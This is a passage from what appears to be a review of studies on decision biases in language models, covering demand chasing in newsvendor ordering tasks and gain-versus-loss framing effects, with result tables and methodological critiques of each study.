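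Lau and Bearden (2013), in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, made the general point by simulation. They generated orders that did not depend on earlier demand and found that the usual measures reported chasing far too often. They proposed the simple correlation instead. Kirshner and Moritz (2020) replied in *Comment on “Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited”* that the false positives came from autocorrelation, meaning that successive values in a series are related. They still recommend regressions based on partial adjustment, which in their simplest form fit

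q(t) − q(t−1) = φ × (d(t−1) − q(t−1)) + noise,

where φ is the fraction of the gap that the buyer closes.

This equation could mislead because the previous order appears on both sides with a minus sign, so when it happens to be high, both sides are low. For the random buyer above, the fitted φ would be about one half, although the true response to demand is zero. Entering the previous order and the previous demand as separate terms removes the problem in this example.

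The correlation ignores how much orders change, so a model whose orders moved between 149 and 151 in step with demand would score close to 1 and lose almost nothing. It is also noisy in short runs. Zhao and colleagues' 20 rounds give only 19 pairs of order and previous demand, so a buyer who ignores demand will quite often get a correlation as large as 0.3 in either direction.

### Whether models chase more than people

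Liu and colleagues conclude that models greatly amplify the human tendency to move orders toward the last demand. Their most striking figures come from GPT-4o when demand was uniform and the low-margin product came first. It moved its order toward the last demand in 82.5% of decisions after errors in the smallest quarter and in 100% after errors in the largest quarter. The Duke students mostly kept their orders unchanged.

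By contrast, Zhao and colleagues report that their five models, including GPT-4o, chased demand less than people do. But their discussion gives no correlation for any model and no human figure for comparison, so the claim is hard to check.

Liu and colleagues' percentages include decisions in which the order did not change. The table below instead gives the share of changed orders that moved toward the last demand. The bottom row shows the random buyer.

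| Buyer | Low margin first, smallest errors | Low margin first, largest errors | High margin first, smallest errors | High margin first, largest errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duke students | 64% | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 92% | 79% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 12% | 91% |
| LLaMA-8B | 46% | 69% | 44% | 82% |
| Random orders | 53% | 83% | 53% | 83% |

LLaMA-8B's changes went toward demand less often than the random buyer's in every column, so there is no evidence here that it chased demand. GPT-4's went toward demand more often than the random buyer's in every column, most clearly after small errors, and it probably did chase demand. GPT-4o's results conflict. After small errors, 93% of its changes went toward demand when it had started with the low margin, but only 12% did when it had started with the high margin. Liu and colleagues suggest that long-term anchoring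 overrode the latest demand in the high-margin case, but they don't explain why it would do so only in that case.

Sampling noise may explain part of this. The table gives no counts, but many of the original percentages match fractions with small denominators (92.9% is 13/14, for example), so some cells may rest on fewer than 20 decisions.

The models and the students differed most clearly in how often they changed their orders. The students repeated their previous order 64% of the time, while no model in these conditions did so more than 19% of the time. When students who had started with the high margin changed their orders after a large error, they moved toward demand about as often as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each round, the prompt asked the models for a "new ordering decision" and an explanation, which may have encouraged them to change their orders. The temperature of 1.0 would also have made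 exact repeats less likely.

The prompts may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues' template shows only the previous round's results, so agents see just one past demand. Zhao and colleagues' agents saw a record of several recent rounds, in which any single demand stands out less.

The very stable orders in Feng and colleagues' experiment are compatible with this. The order sequences from three repeated runs correlated above 0.99. The round-by-round prompt left out earlier demands, so the model couldn't adjust its orders toward them.

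GPT-4 probably chased demand under one prompt, but it is unclear whether GPT-4o did. A useful next test would vary only the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, ideally using current models. Publishing the orders would let others apply either measure.

### Choices learned only from outcomes

A simpler task provides stronger evidence that models overreact to the latest outcome. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had models and people choose between options A and B 100 times. The choosers got no description of the odds, so they had to learn from results. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid.

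Horowitz and Plonsky tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small conversational models from 2024, in two formats each. In one format, the earlier rounds appeared only further up the conversation. In the other, every new prompt also listed all past choices and payoffs. They ran 40 agents for each combination of model, format and task. They also tested 110 people, each of whom did one of the four tasks.

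| Option A | Option B | Better on average | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for certain | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A | 71% | 74–90% |
| 0 for certain | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | B | 28% | 14–49% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, paying whenever A pays | B | 91% | 59–96% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, paying only when A doesn't | B | 65% | 50–61% |

On these averages, the models look fairly similar to people. In the first two tasks, both mostly chose as if the rare large outcome mattered less than it does. Both also found the better option more easily when it never paid less than the other.

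The models' round-by-round choices were very different from people's. Horowitz and Plonsky compared both with a rule that always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. Averaged over the tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on model and format, and 67% of people's. After a loss of 10 in the first task, the models avoided option B for one round and then went back to it almost as if the loss hadn't happened.

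People showed two patterns that the models did not. A surprise made them more likely to switch options, even to the one that had just done badly. In the first task, people who had just chosen A switched to B 58% of the time after seeing B lose 10, but only 48% of the time after seeing B gain 1. People's sensitivity to a rare event was also lowest three rounds after it happened and then grew again.

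Here the choosers don't know the odds, so the last outcome carries some information, but no more than any other outcome. In the fourth task, B earns 4.5 points a round on average and A earns 3. Someone who always picks whichever option paid more in the last round chooses each about half the time and earns 3.75. In the conversation format, both models did this in essentially every round of the task.

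Showing the models the whole record did not fix this, although it helped Gemini 1.5 Flash, which chose the better option 96% of the time in the third task and 61% in the fourth. So a lack of information can't be the whole cause. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that training to predict the next word teaches a model to give recent text more weight. This is plausible but they don't test it, and it doesn't explain why the two models used the same record so differently.

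The rule also failed in one case, when GPT-4o mini did the second task in the conversation format and followed the last winner in only 56% of its choices. A different rule, which repeats an option only if that option has just given a positive score, matched 92% of its choices. Because A gave no points and B usually lost one, this rule mostly alternates between them, which is consistent with GPT-4o mini choosing B 49% of the time.

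### Which margin comes first

The starting margin affected GPT-4o's orders much more than those of the other two models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with uniform demand, GPT-4o ordered about 21 more units of the low-margin product when that product came second than when it came first. GPT-4 ordered about 7 more, and LLaMA-8B ordered about 3 fewer.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless find the effect in all three, based mainly on the direction of changes. GPT-4 moved toward demand 77.5% of the time in its first four rounds with the high-margin product, and 80% of the time just after switching to the low-margin one. They take this persistence as a sign that early experience anchors later behaviour, but a model that chased demand equally at every margin, with no memory of the first product, would produce the same two numbers. With lognormal demand, GPT-4o's rate fell from 85.7% to 42.9% after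 the switch, and they also attribute this to initial conditions. Counting both a steady rate and a halved one as support makes this a weak test of the hypothesis.

Their human comparison contains an error. They list mean adjustment scores of 0.24 and −0.27 for people who saw the low margin first, which would imply that these people ordered about 170 units of the low-margin product. In Schweitzer and Cachon's paper, those two numbers are the average sizes of adjustments toward and away from the last demand. Schweitzer and Cachon found no significant effect of presentation order on how much the students ordered.

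The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the way models attend to early cues in the text. If the prompt showed only the previous round, as their template does, later prompts no longer contained those cues. The starting margin could then have influenced later rounds mainly through the previous order, with each order anchoring the next. Removing the previous order from the prompt would test this.

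### Whether orders improve over rounds

Fifteen rounds of feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the best order. For each model, product and demand shape, Liu and colleagues fitted a line to the size of the error over time. Without the formula in the prompt, errors shrank in eight of the 18 cases and grew in ten. GPT-4's error on the low-margin product with uniform demand grew by about 0.8 units a round, or 11 units from start to finish. GPT-4 also showed the largest improvement, 1.9 units a round, on the high-margin product with lognormal demand. Liu and colleagues report no standard errors for the slopes, and this mix of increases and decreases is roughly what one would expect if the models were learning nothing.

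Giving GPT-4 the formula did not stop the drift, and its error on the low-margin product still grew by about 1.2 units a round. In one reply from this condition, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 and that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. The formula's answer for that product is 75, so either GPT-4 got the ratio wrong or Liu and colleagues attached the reply to the wrong condition.

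The Duke students' average orders didn't improve either, but the students did change their orders less often over time. Schweitzer and Cachon report that those who started with the high-margin product made an average of 3.8 changes in rounds 2 to 8 and 1.9 in rounds 24 to 30. The models' orders may have settled somewhat too. Liu and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in a model's order changes was explained by its previous error, early and late in the 15 rounds. That share seems to have fallen in 13 of the 18 cases, although such regressions can suffer from the same artefact as the other measures.

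Horowitz and Plonsky found little improvement over 100 rounds in the choice tasks. The main exceptions were in the third and fourth tasks, where people improved mostly in the early rounds and the version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with the full record improved slowly throughout.

### When demand really does change

A real shop doesn't know its demand distribution, and the distribution may change. When it does, recent sales should get extra weight. If average demand drifts slowly, a good forecast moves part of the way toward each new demand figure, as the chasing rule does with φ = 0.3. It is hard, though, to tell a real change in demand from random variation.

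*InventoryBench* tests this on newer models, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash treated random variation as a rise in average demand. Demand came from an unchanging bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. After demands of 122, 121 and 145, the model concluded that the average had risen above 130 and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five demands were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

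Demand has about a 4% chance of reaching 145 or more in any one period, so it will probably do so at least once in a 50-period run. The model could see five earlier demands as well as those from the run itself. Adding a demand of 145 to a record of that length should have raised its estimate of the average by about 3 units.

The design of the agent may have made the error last longer. The program called the model afresh each period and included in the prompt any notes the model had written about lasting changes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a note about a new, higher level of demand, which then appeared in its next prompt. Two periods later it revised the level down to about 113 but still dated the change to the period of the high draw. However, its instructions were to be conservative and record only changes backed by evidence.

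One mistake doesn't show that reacting to the latest outcome is a bad policy overall. In one condition of the same benchmark, the model only forecasts demand, and a standard rule turns the forecast into an order. The researchers compared this with applying the same rule to the average of all past demand. The scores below are profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

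| Demand | Plain average | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanging | 0.802 | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.794 |
| Sudden rise | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.789 |
| Sudden fall | 0.557 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.791 | 0.770 | 0.709 |
| Downward trend | 0.521 | 0.657 | 0.665 | 0.560 |
| Each demand related to the last | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.719 | 0.743 |

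When demand was stable, false alarms made Gemini 3 Flash's forecasts about 0.02 worse than the plain average. When demand rose or fell permanently, its forecasts were between 0.03 and 0.17 better. GPT-5 Mini lost less in the stable case and gained less in the others, which is consistent with more cautious forecasting. The plain average is a weak baseline here because it weights demand before and after a change equally. A statistical method for detecting changes might do as well as the models or better.

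The last row covers the only problems designed so that the latest demand helps predict later demand. In one version, the best forecast for the next period moves 70% of the way from the long-run average to the last demand, so a demand of 140 should raise the forecast from 100 to 128. In another, a high demand tends to precede a low one, so the same demand should lower the forecast to 88. All three models did worse than the plain average on these problems. Some had a four-period delivery delay, by which time the last demand matters very little, but Gemini 3 Flash also did slightly worse than the average when deliveries were immediate.

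## Gain and loss wording in single risky choices

Researchers test for a framing effect by describing the same choice in two ways, giving each description to the model in a fresh conversation, and comparing the answers. The effect can appear without any history, unlike demand chasing, which an agent can show only after it has seen some demand.

As a rough scale from human results, the gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points in the original 600-lives experiment, and the smaller effect in later replications corresponds to roughly 25 to 30 points.

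### Early tests

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a set of classic psychology problems and reported in 2023 that it showed a framing effect. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to operations managers. INFORMS, which published the journal version, said in a press release, *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), that the models showed human-like biases in nearly half of the tests. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but sometimes more biased in matters of judgement.

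Chen and colleagues list framing among the things that can influence the models' preferences, but some of their test problems change more than the frame. They used the 600-lives problem and two business versions of it. In one business version, a factory manager expects a strike. Under the gain wording, the safe strategy is temporary labour and overtime, and the gamble is a third-party manufacturer. Under the loss wording, the safe strategy relies on staff who aren't striking, and the gamble is emergency negotiation with the union. A model that gambles only under the loss wording may be responding to the option of negotiation rather than to the frame.

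Chen and colleagues' results for plain gambles are easier to interpret. Kahneman and Tversky had found that 80% of people chose a certain gain of $3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining $4,000, but only 8% chose a certain loss of $3,000 over an 80% chance of losing $4,000. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred the certain loss, which is the smaller loss on average ($3,000 against $3,200). With gains, GPT-4 mostly took the certain $3,000, although it gambled when the question was about expanding a factory.

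So GPT-4 did not show the pattern that prospect theory describes. If a model gambles more when options are described in terms of deaths, this framing effect may therefore not come from a general tendency to gamble when facing losses.

More capable models were not more consistent, at least among those from 2023 and 2024. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several generations of models six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, larger and newer models did better.

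In one of their examples, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Someone else receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both cases, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

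### Six models and four scenarios

The most detailed test of framing in single choices is *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026). They collected 11,519 choices from six models released in 2024 and 2025. All six answered directly, with Gemini's thinking step turned off. They tested no reasoning models, which Luise Ge and colleagues had found largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

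Each scenario puts 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps 200 units for certain, and the gamble keeps all 600 or none. The gamble's chance of success is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, so both options keep 200 units on average. For the fund and the wildfire, the scenario gives only a range of 10% to 50%. Neither option is therefore correct in general, and the test is whether the model makes the same choice under the gain and loss wordings.

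In the original set, the outbreak and fund scenarios used gain wording and the storm and wildfire scenarios used loss wording, so a difference between the two pairs could have come from the topics rather than the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the opposite wording. They also had another model write two paraphrases of each original. Each of the six models answered every version 30 times at each level of information, at a temperature of 1.0 and with the two options in random order.

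Their main comparison uses the original and mirrored versions, with 120 runs per wording. The gap in the table is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points. The last three columns give the gap when the model could first read up to two, three or four cards with more information about the options.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
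| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models chose the gamble much more often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as large as the one people show in replications of the 600-lives problem, and the other five models had larger gaps. Llama 4 Maverick came close to reversing its answer completely. The comparison with people is loose because a gap among people reflects how many of them the wording sways, while a gap among repeated runs reflects how often it sways a single model.

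The exact phrasing also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand compared the original scenarios with paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. The no-card gap differed by 7 to 50 points between versions, depending on the model. A framing test that uses one vignette with one phrasing could therefore make the same model look fairly steady or very easily swayed.

### What reading more changed

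A model with more to read might rely less on the wording. The seven cards in the experiment were called Cost, Benefits, Timing, Reliability, Worst case, Side effects, and Who is affected, and each had one line about each option. The model saw the scenario and the card names, chose which cards to open, and answered A or B after reading them. It nearly always opened as many as it could.

With two cards, every model's gap was smaller than with none, and GPT-4.1's eventually fell from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o mini's fell from 60 to 36 and then rose to 66. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this standard: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. (When they included the paraphrases, which give the original scenarios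 three times the weight of the mirrored ones, GPT-4.1 met it from two cards and GPT-4o from three.)

This is weak evidence that information removes framing effects, partly because the format of the prompt changed along with the information. The model answered in one step without cards, but with cards it first had to decide what to read. That extra step might have changed its choices by itself, and there was no condition with blank cards to check this.

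The format was the same for two, three and four cards, so comparisons among those limits avoid this problem, but their results are much less encouraging. Between two and four cards, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o mini.

The cards also favoured the safe option. The outbreak cards gave the gamble a two-week delay and unknown side effects, and the wildfire cards described total loss as "likely" if the gamble went ahead. Only the Benefits card contained a point in the gamble's favour. Most models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so reasons against the gamble could move many answers to the safe option only under loss wording. This would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording as before.

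A further complication is that the cards contained both wordings. The Benefits card described what each option would save, and the Worst case card described what it would lose. A model that opened both had read the choice as both a gain and a loss, however the scenario was worded.

This last problem probably explains less than the other two. With a limit of two cards, GPT-4.1 opened Benefits in 12% of its runs and Qwen3 in 20%. Even if all of those runs had loss wording, at least three quarters of GPT-4.1's loss-worded runs and 60% of Qwen3's included no card that described outcomes as savings. Yet the gap fell to 11 points for GPT-4.1 and 2 for Qwen3. The cards' lean towards one option and the extra step seem likelier causes. An experiment with equally good arguments for both options, and a two-step version without information, would distinguish them.

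Adding up the choices with two, three and four cards gives the gap for each topic.

| Model | Outbreak | Reserve fund | Storm | Wildfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16 | −1 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 2 | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 12 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 79 | 40 | 42 |

Almost all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak. For Qwen3, Gemini and Llama, the gaps were larger for the outbreak and the storm, where the gamble had exactly a one-in-three chance of success, than for the fund and the wildfire, where the Worst case card described total loss as likely. We would expect this pattern if the cards' arguments against the gamble accounted for much of the reduction in the gap.

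GPT-4o mini doesn't fit any of this. Its largest gap was for the fund, and it gambled more under loss wording as it read more cards. Its increased use of the Benefits card doesn't seem to explain this. It opened that card in 41% of runs with a limit of two cards and 86% with a limit of four, but GPT-4.1's use of the card rose more steeply, from 12% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's gap shrank.

### The student comparison

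Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios and the same cards to 198 Penn State students, who made 792 decisions. Overall, the students chose the safe option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% in the loss scenarios, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 19 points when students had opened at most one card, −4 after two or three cards, and 6 after all four. The last two figures are not clearly different from zero.

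The experiment can't show that reading more made the students less sensitive to wording. Each student decided how many cards to open, so the groups may have differed in interest or patience. The gain scenarios always came first and concerned the outbreak and the fund. By the loss scenarios, students were opening all four cards in 34% of decisions, down from 54%. The 19-point gap could therefore reflect topic or fatigue as well as wording. The evidence that the gap depended on the number of cards opened was also borderline, with a p-value of 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in another.

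In the gain scenarios, students chose the safe option in about two thirds of decisions regardless of how many cards they had opened, so the cards' arguments against the gamble had no visible effect on them. The models, with cards available, chose the safe option in at least 96% of gain-worded runs.

Other studies of added information found mixed results. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, on eight biases with five levels of detail in the prompt. More detail reduced most of the biases, by at most 14.9%. One of their framing examples compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, so extra detail may help just by making the arithmetic easier. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a rational investor helped modestly, but versions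 of the instruction with more useful information did not.

### The same gamble in different stories

Changing the story around a gamble can affect a model's choice more than changing a few words in it. Payne (2025) wrote seven new scenarios for *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, each with three options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. All three options are worth half a point on average. Payne gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking step, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and ran each combination of model, scenario and frame 25 times.

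Payne scored the choices 0, 1 or 2, from safest to riskiest, and subtracted the gain-frame average from the loss-frame average. A positive number means riskier choices in the loss frame, as prospect theory predicts.

| Scenario | Lowest and highest effect among the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Last two minutes of a championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Naval crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
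| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade dispute | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The effects vary a lot with the story. Payne concludes that models have absorbed people's habits of judgement through language, and that each kind of story triggers different habits. A simpler explanation for the largest effect and the only consistent reversal is that the two frames in each of those scenarios describe different facts.

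In the gain frame of the championship scenario, the game is tied. A certain lead of half a point would win it, while the riskiest option offers only a 25% chance of a lead. In the loss frame, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, and the safe option only prevents the deficit from growing by half a point, which is worthless to a coach who wants to win. GPT-4o gave this reason in one reply and chose the all-out attack. Although the options have the same average points, they offer different chances of winning, so switching options between frames is a sensible strategy.

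The career scenario has the same problem in the other direction. The loss frame describes a declining industry with widespread layoffs, and the gain frame describes a professional with growing opportunities. A guaranteed job is worth more to someone who may soon lose theirs. The models took the guaranteed job 87% of the time in the loss frame and 42% of the time in the gain frame. Their choices may be good advice in both cases.

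The border and naval scenarios are fairer tests, though even there the loss frame adds a threat of permanent loss. In English, the effects were positive for all five models but much smaller than in the championship game. By Payne's count, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military decisions, yet it took somewhat more risk in the loss frame. A model that finds three options equal on average still has to choose one on other grounds, so this isn't a mathematical error.

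Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the decision in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. Both models labelled the options equivalent in nearly every run. When Payne required a choice, they always chose the certain option in both frames.

Payne takes this as proof that the bias lies in the language, but removing the story also removed the tied game, the layoffs and the foreign troops. The notation may also have determined the answer. In the replies Payne prints, o3's calculations make the value of an outcome proportional to its size, which implies a risk-neutral decision-maker. If the prompt specified this, indifference was correct by definition. The forced choices are more informative because the calculation did not favour the certain option. They suggest that GPT-4o and o3 default to the certain option when nothing else distinguishes the options, which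 fits GPT-4's preference for certainty in Chen and colleagues' plain gambles.

### A vote among independent agents

Wording can also change choices that involve no stated odds. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a hypothetical vote between options A and B. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times, in separate conversations, and could not communicate with other agents.

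In one wording, which starts with the individual, a person who chooses A will survive, and a person who chooses B will die if fewer than half of people choose B. In the other, which starts with the group, if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The shift varied by model family, with Mistral's models going from 0% to 100% and DeepSeek's from 25% to 35%.

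Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, which is nearly true, except that the group wording doesn't cover an exact tie. More importantly, only the individual wording states that choosing A guarantees survival. With the group wording, the model has to infer this from what happens to everyone else. Some models may have missed the inference, and others may have made it but given more weight to the outcome for the group. The gap between the wordings was 25 points in runs with visible thinking and 76 in runs without it. The two sets of runs came from different mixtures of models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

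The result matters for systems that run many copies of a model in parallel, because one prompt could push every copy in the same direction. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes framing effects stronger, but this is a guess, because none of their conditions let the agents communicate.

### Advice and restated probabilities

People often ask models for advice rather than a choice, and newer models are sensitive to wording there too. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, legal disputes, and education and careers. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The prompt gives either a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance of no positive financial outcome. The model must answer yes, no or uncertain and briefly explain why.

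Across seven models and four probability levels, the recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was highest for GPT-4o mini (63%), followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 33%), GPT-4.1 mini (29%), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both 23%), and Qwen3-VL-235B (22%). Randomness can't account for most of these changes, because answers differed only 7% of the time when the researchers repeated identical prompts with three of the models.

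Models switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases, so a test that counted only these reversals would have missed nearly all of the effect. The most common change was from being uncertain under the gain wording to advising against the action under the loss wording. The next most common was from yes to uncertain.

Loss wording made the risky action less popular in the advice task, whereas it makes the gamble more popular in the 600-lives problem. The effects differ because loss wording makes both options sound worse in the 600-lives problem, including the certain one, while in the advice task it draws attention only to the possible failure of the proposed action. Mentioning an action's failure rate can make a model less likely to favour it even if the model doesn't have the attitudes to risk described by prospect theory.

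The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rewrote the prompt to state both probabilities in a standard form: a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not. This cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. The other kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the phrasing was positive or negative. That cut the rate only to 22.8%.

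The standard form succeeds without making the models less sensitive to wording. It turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is about what one would expect from repeating any prompt.

Putting questions into a standard form is still a useful remedy, because a program can do it automatically before the model sees them, provided it recognises the probability and the event correctly. The choice of standard form could still affect the answer. A sentence that puts success first might lead to more favourable advice than one that puts failure first, which would be easy to test by swapping the two halves. Consistent advice can also be bad, because most of the scenarios don't contain enough information to say what the user should do.

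When the models were told to ignore the phrasing, with the gain and loss wordings still in place, about two thirds of the effect remained.

### Why wording changes the choice

Payne's explanation, that models learn framing effects from human language, is plausible but hard to test. People write about certain death and certain rescue in very different ways, and a model trained to continue their texts could pick up the difference. Bini and colleagues suggest that training models on people's ratings of their answers could also produce these effects, because it may favour answers that match human preferences. Both explanations predict the direction of the effect in the 600-lives problem, but not that five of Chandramouli and Gernand's six models would be more sensitive to framing than people usually are. Comparing models before and after training on human ratings would test Bini and colleagues'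 suggestion.

The models may also have recognised the 600-lives problem, which is one of the most famous in psychology. The outbreak scenario closely resembles it, and with cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were sensitive to wording almost only in that scenario. The other scenarios cover different topics but keep the same numbers (600 units at risk, 200 saved and 400 lost), so a model could recognise them even in a story about a wildfire.

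But recognition doesn't explain everything, because the wording also changed the answers to the startup question and most of the other advice scenarios, which look nothing like the 600-lives problem. The effect of recognition is also unclear. A model that recognised the problem might repeat the typical human answers, or it might treat the options as equivalent and choose the same one each time. Testing the same scenarios with new numbers would show how much recognition contributes.

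The remaining explanation is that the two wordings often don't mean quite the same thing. This is clearly true of Payne's championship game and Chen and colleagues' strike problem, and it is also true of the outbreak scenario. The introduction says that the disease will "affect" 600 people, not that it will kill them. "200 people are saved" therefore leaves the fate of the other 400 open, whereas the mirrored version says that 400 people will die. A model that chooses the safe option only in the first case may be responding to this difference in meaning.

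Even the original 600-lives problem may have this weakness. Payne cites David Mandel's finding that the effect in people largely disappears once one accounts for how they read the numbers. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the certain option is better than it looks, and if they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, it is worse. Reading the numbers this way makes people more likely to show the usual pattern without being inconsistent.

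In the advice task, the numbers are exact complements, but the choice of words may still carry information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that speakers convey information when they call a glass half empty instead of half full. A user who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account.

Loose wording can't easily explain the framing effect in the storm scenario. The introduction says that 600 units of equipment are under threat, and the safe option either saves 200 or loses 400. Nobody dies, and the chance of success is exact. Even with cards to read, Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option in 98% of runs under gain wording and 51% under loss wording, and GPT-4o mini did so in 99% and 59%. Reading "400 units" as "at least 400" could account for some of this difference. Chandramouli and Gernand included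 the word "exactly" in one paraphrase of the outbreak's gain version and one of the storm's loss version, but never in both the gain and loss versions of the same scenario. A scenario that stated both numbers, 200 saved and 400 lost, and varied only their order would come closer to isolating the effect of wording.

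## Profit and cost wording in repeated ordering

Instructions for ordering stock can also be worded in terms of gains or losses. A shop owner can tell a buyer to earn as much as possible, or to lose as little as possible to leftover stock and missed sales. The same order is best under both instructions, so a buyer who orders differently under the two has responded to the wording.

### Why the two goals agree

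A seller who knew demand D in advance would order exactly D units and earn (p − c)D. A real seller falls short of this because each missed sale gives up p − c and each leftover unit wastes c. For an order of q units,

profit = (p − c)D − [(p − c)(D − q)⁺ + c(q − D)⁺],

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets is the mismatch cost. The first term depends on demand but not on the order, so the order that maximises expected profit also minimises expected mismatch cost.

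In the sample round from Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model ordered 185 wodgets, which cost 3 francs each and sold for 12, and demand was 210. With perfect foresight, the model would have ordered 210 and earned 210 × 9 = 1,890 francs. The 25 missed sales reduced this by 225 francs, to the 1,665 francs shown in the model's feedback.

The same order can appear as a gain or a loss, depending on the wording. With perfect foresight, the high-margin wodget would earn about 1,350 francs a round on average. The best order, 225, earns about 340 francs less because it doesn't always match demand. This result appears as a gain of a little over 1,000 francs under profit wording and as a loss of about 340 under cost wording.

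### The AIM-Bench test

Zhao and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 both versions of the task, with 20 rounds of ordering. The models had to maximize expected profit in the profit version and minimize the shortfall from the expected profit under perfect information in the cost version. Ding Ma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that GPT gambled with losses and preferred certainty with gains in the outbreak problem, so Zhao and colleagues hoped that cost wording would make the models less cautious and improve their orders. They were surprised to find no evidence that the wording reversed the models' risk preferences.

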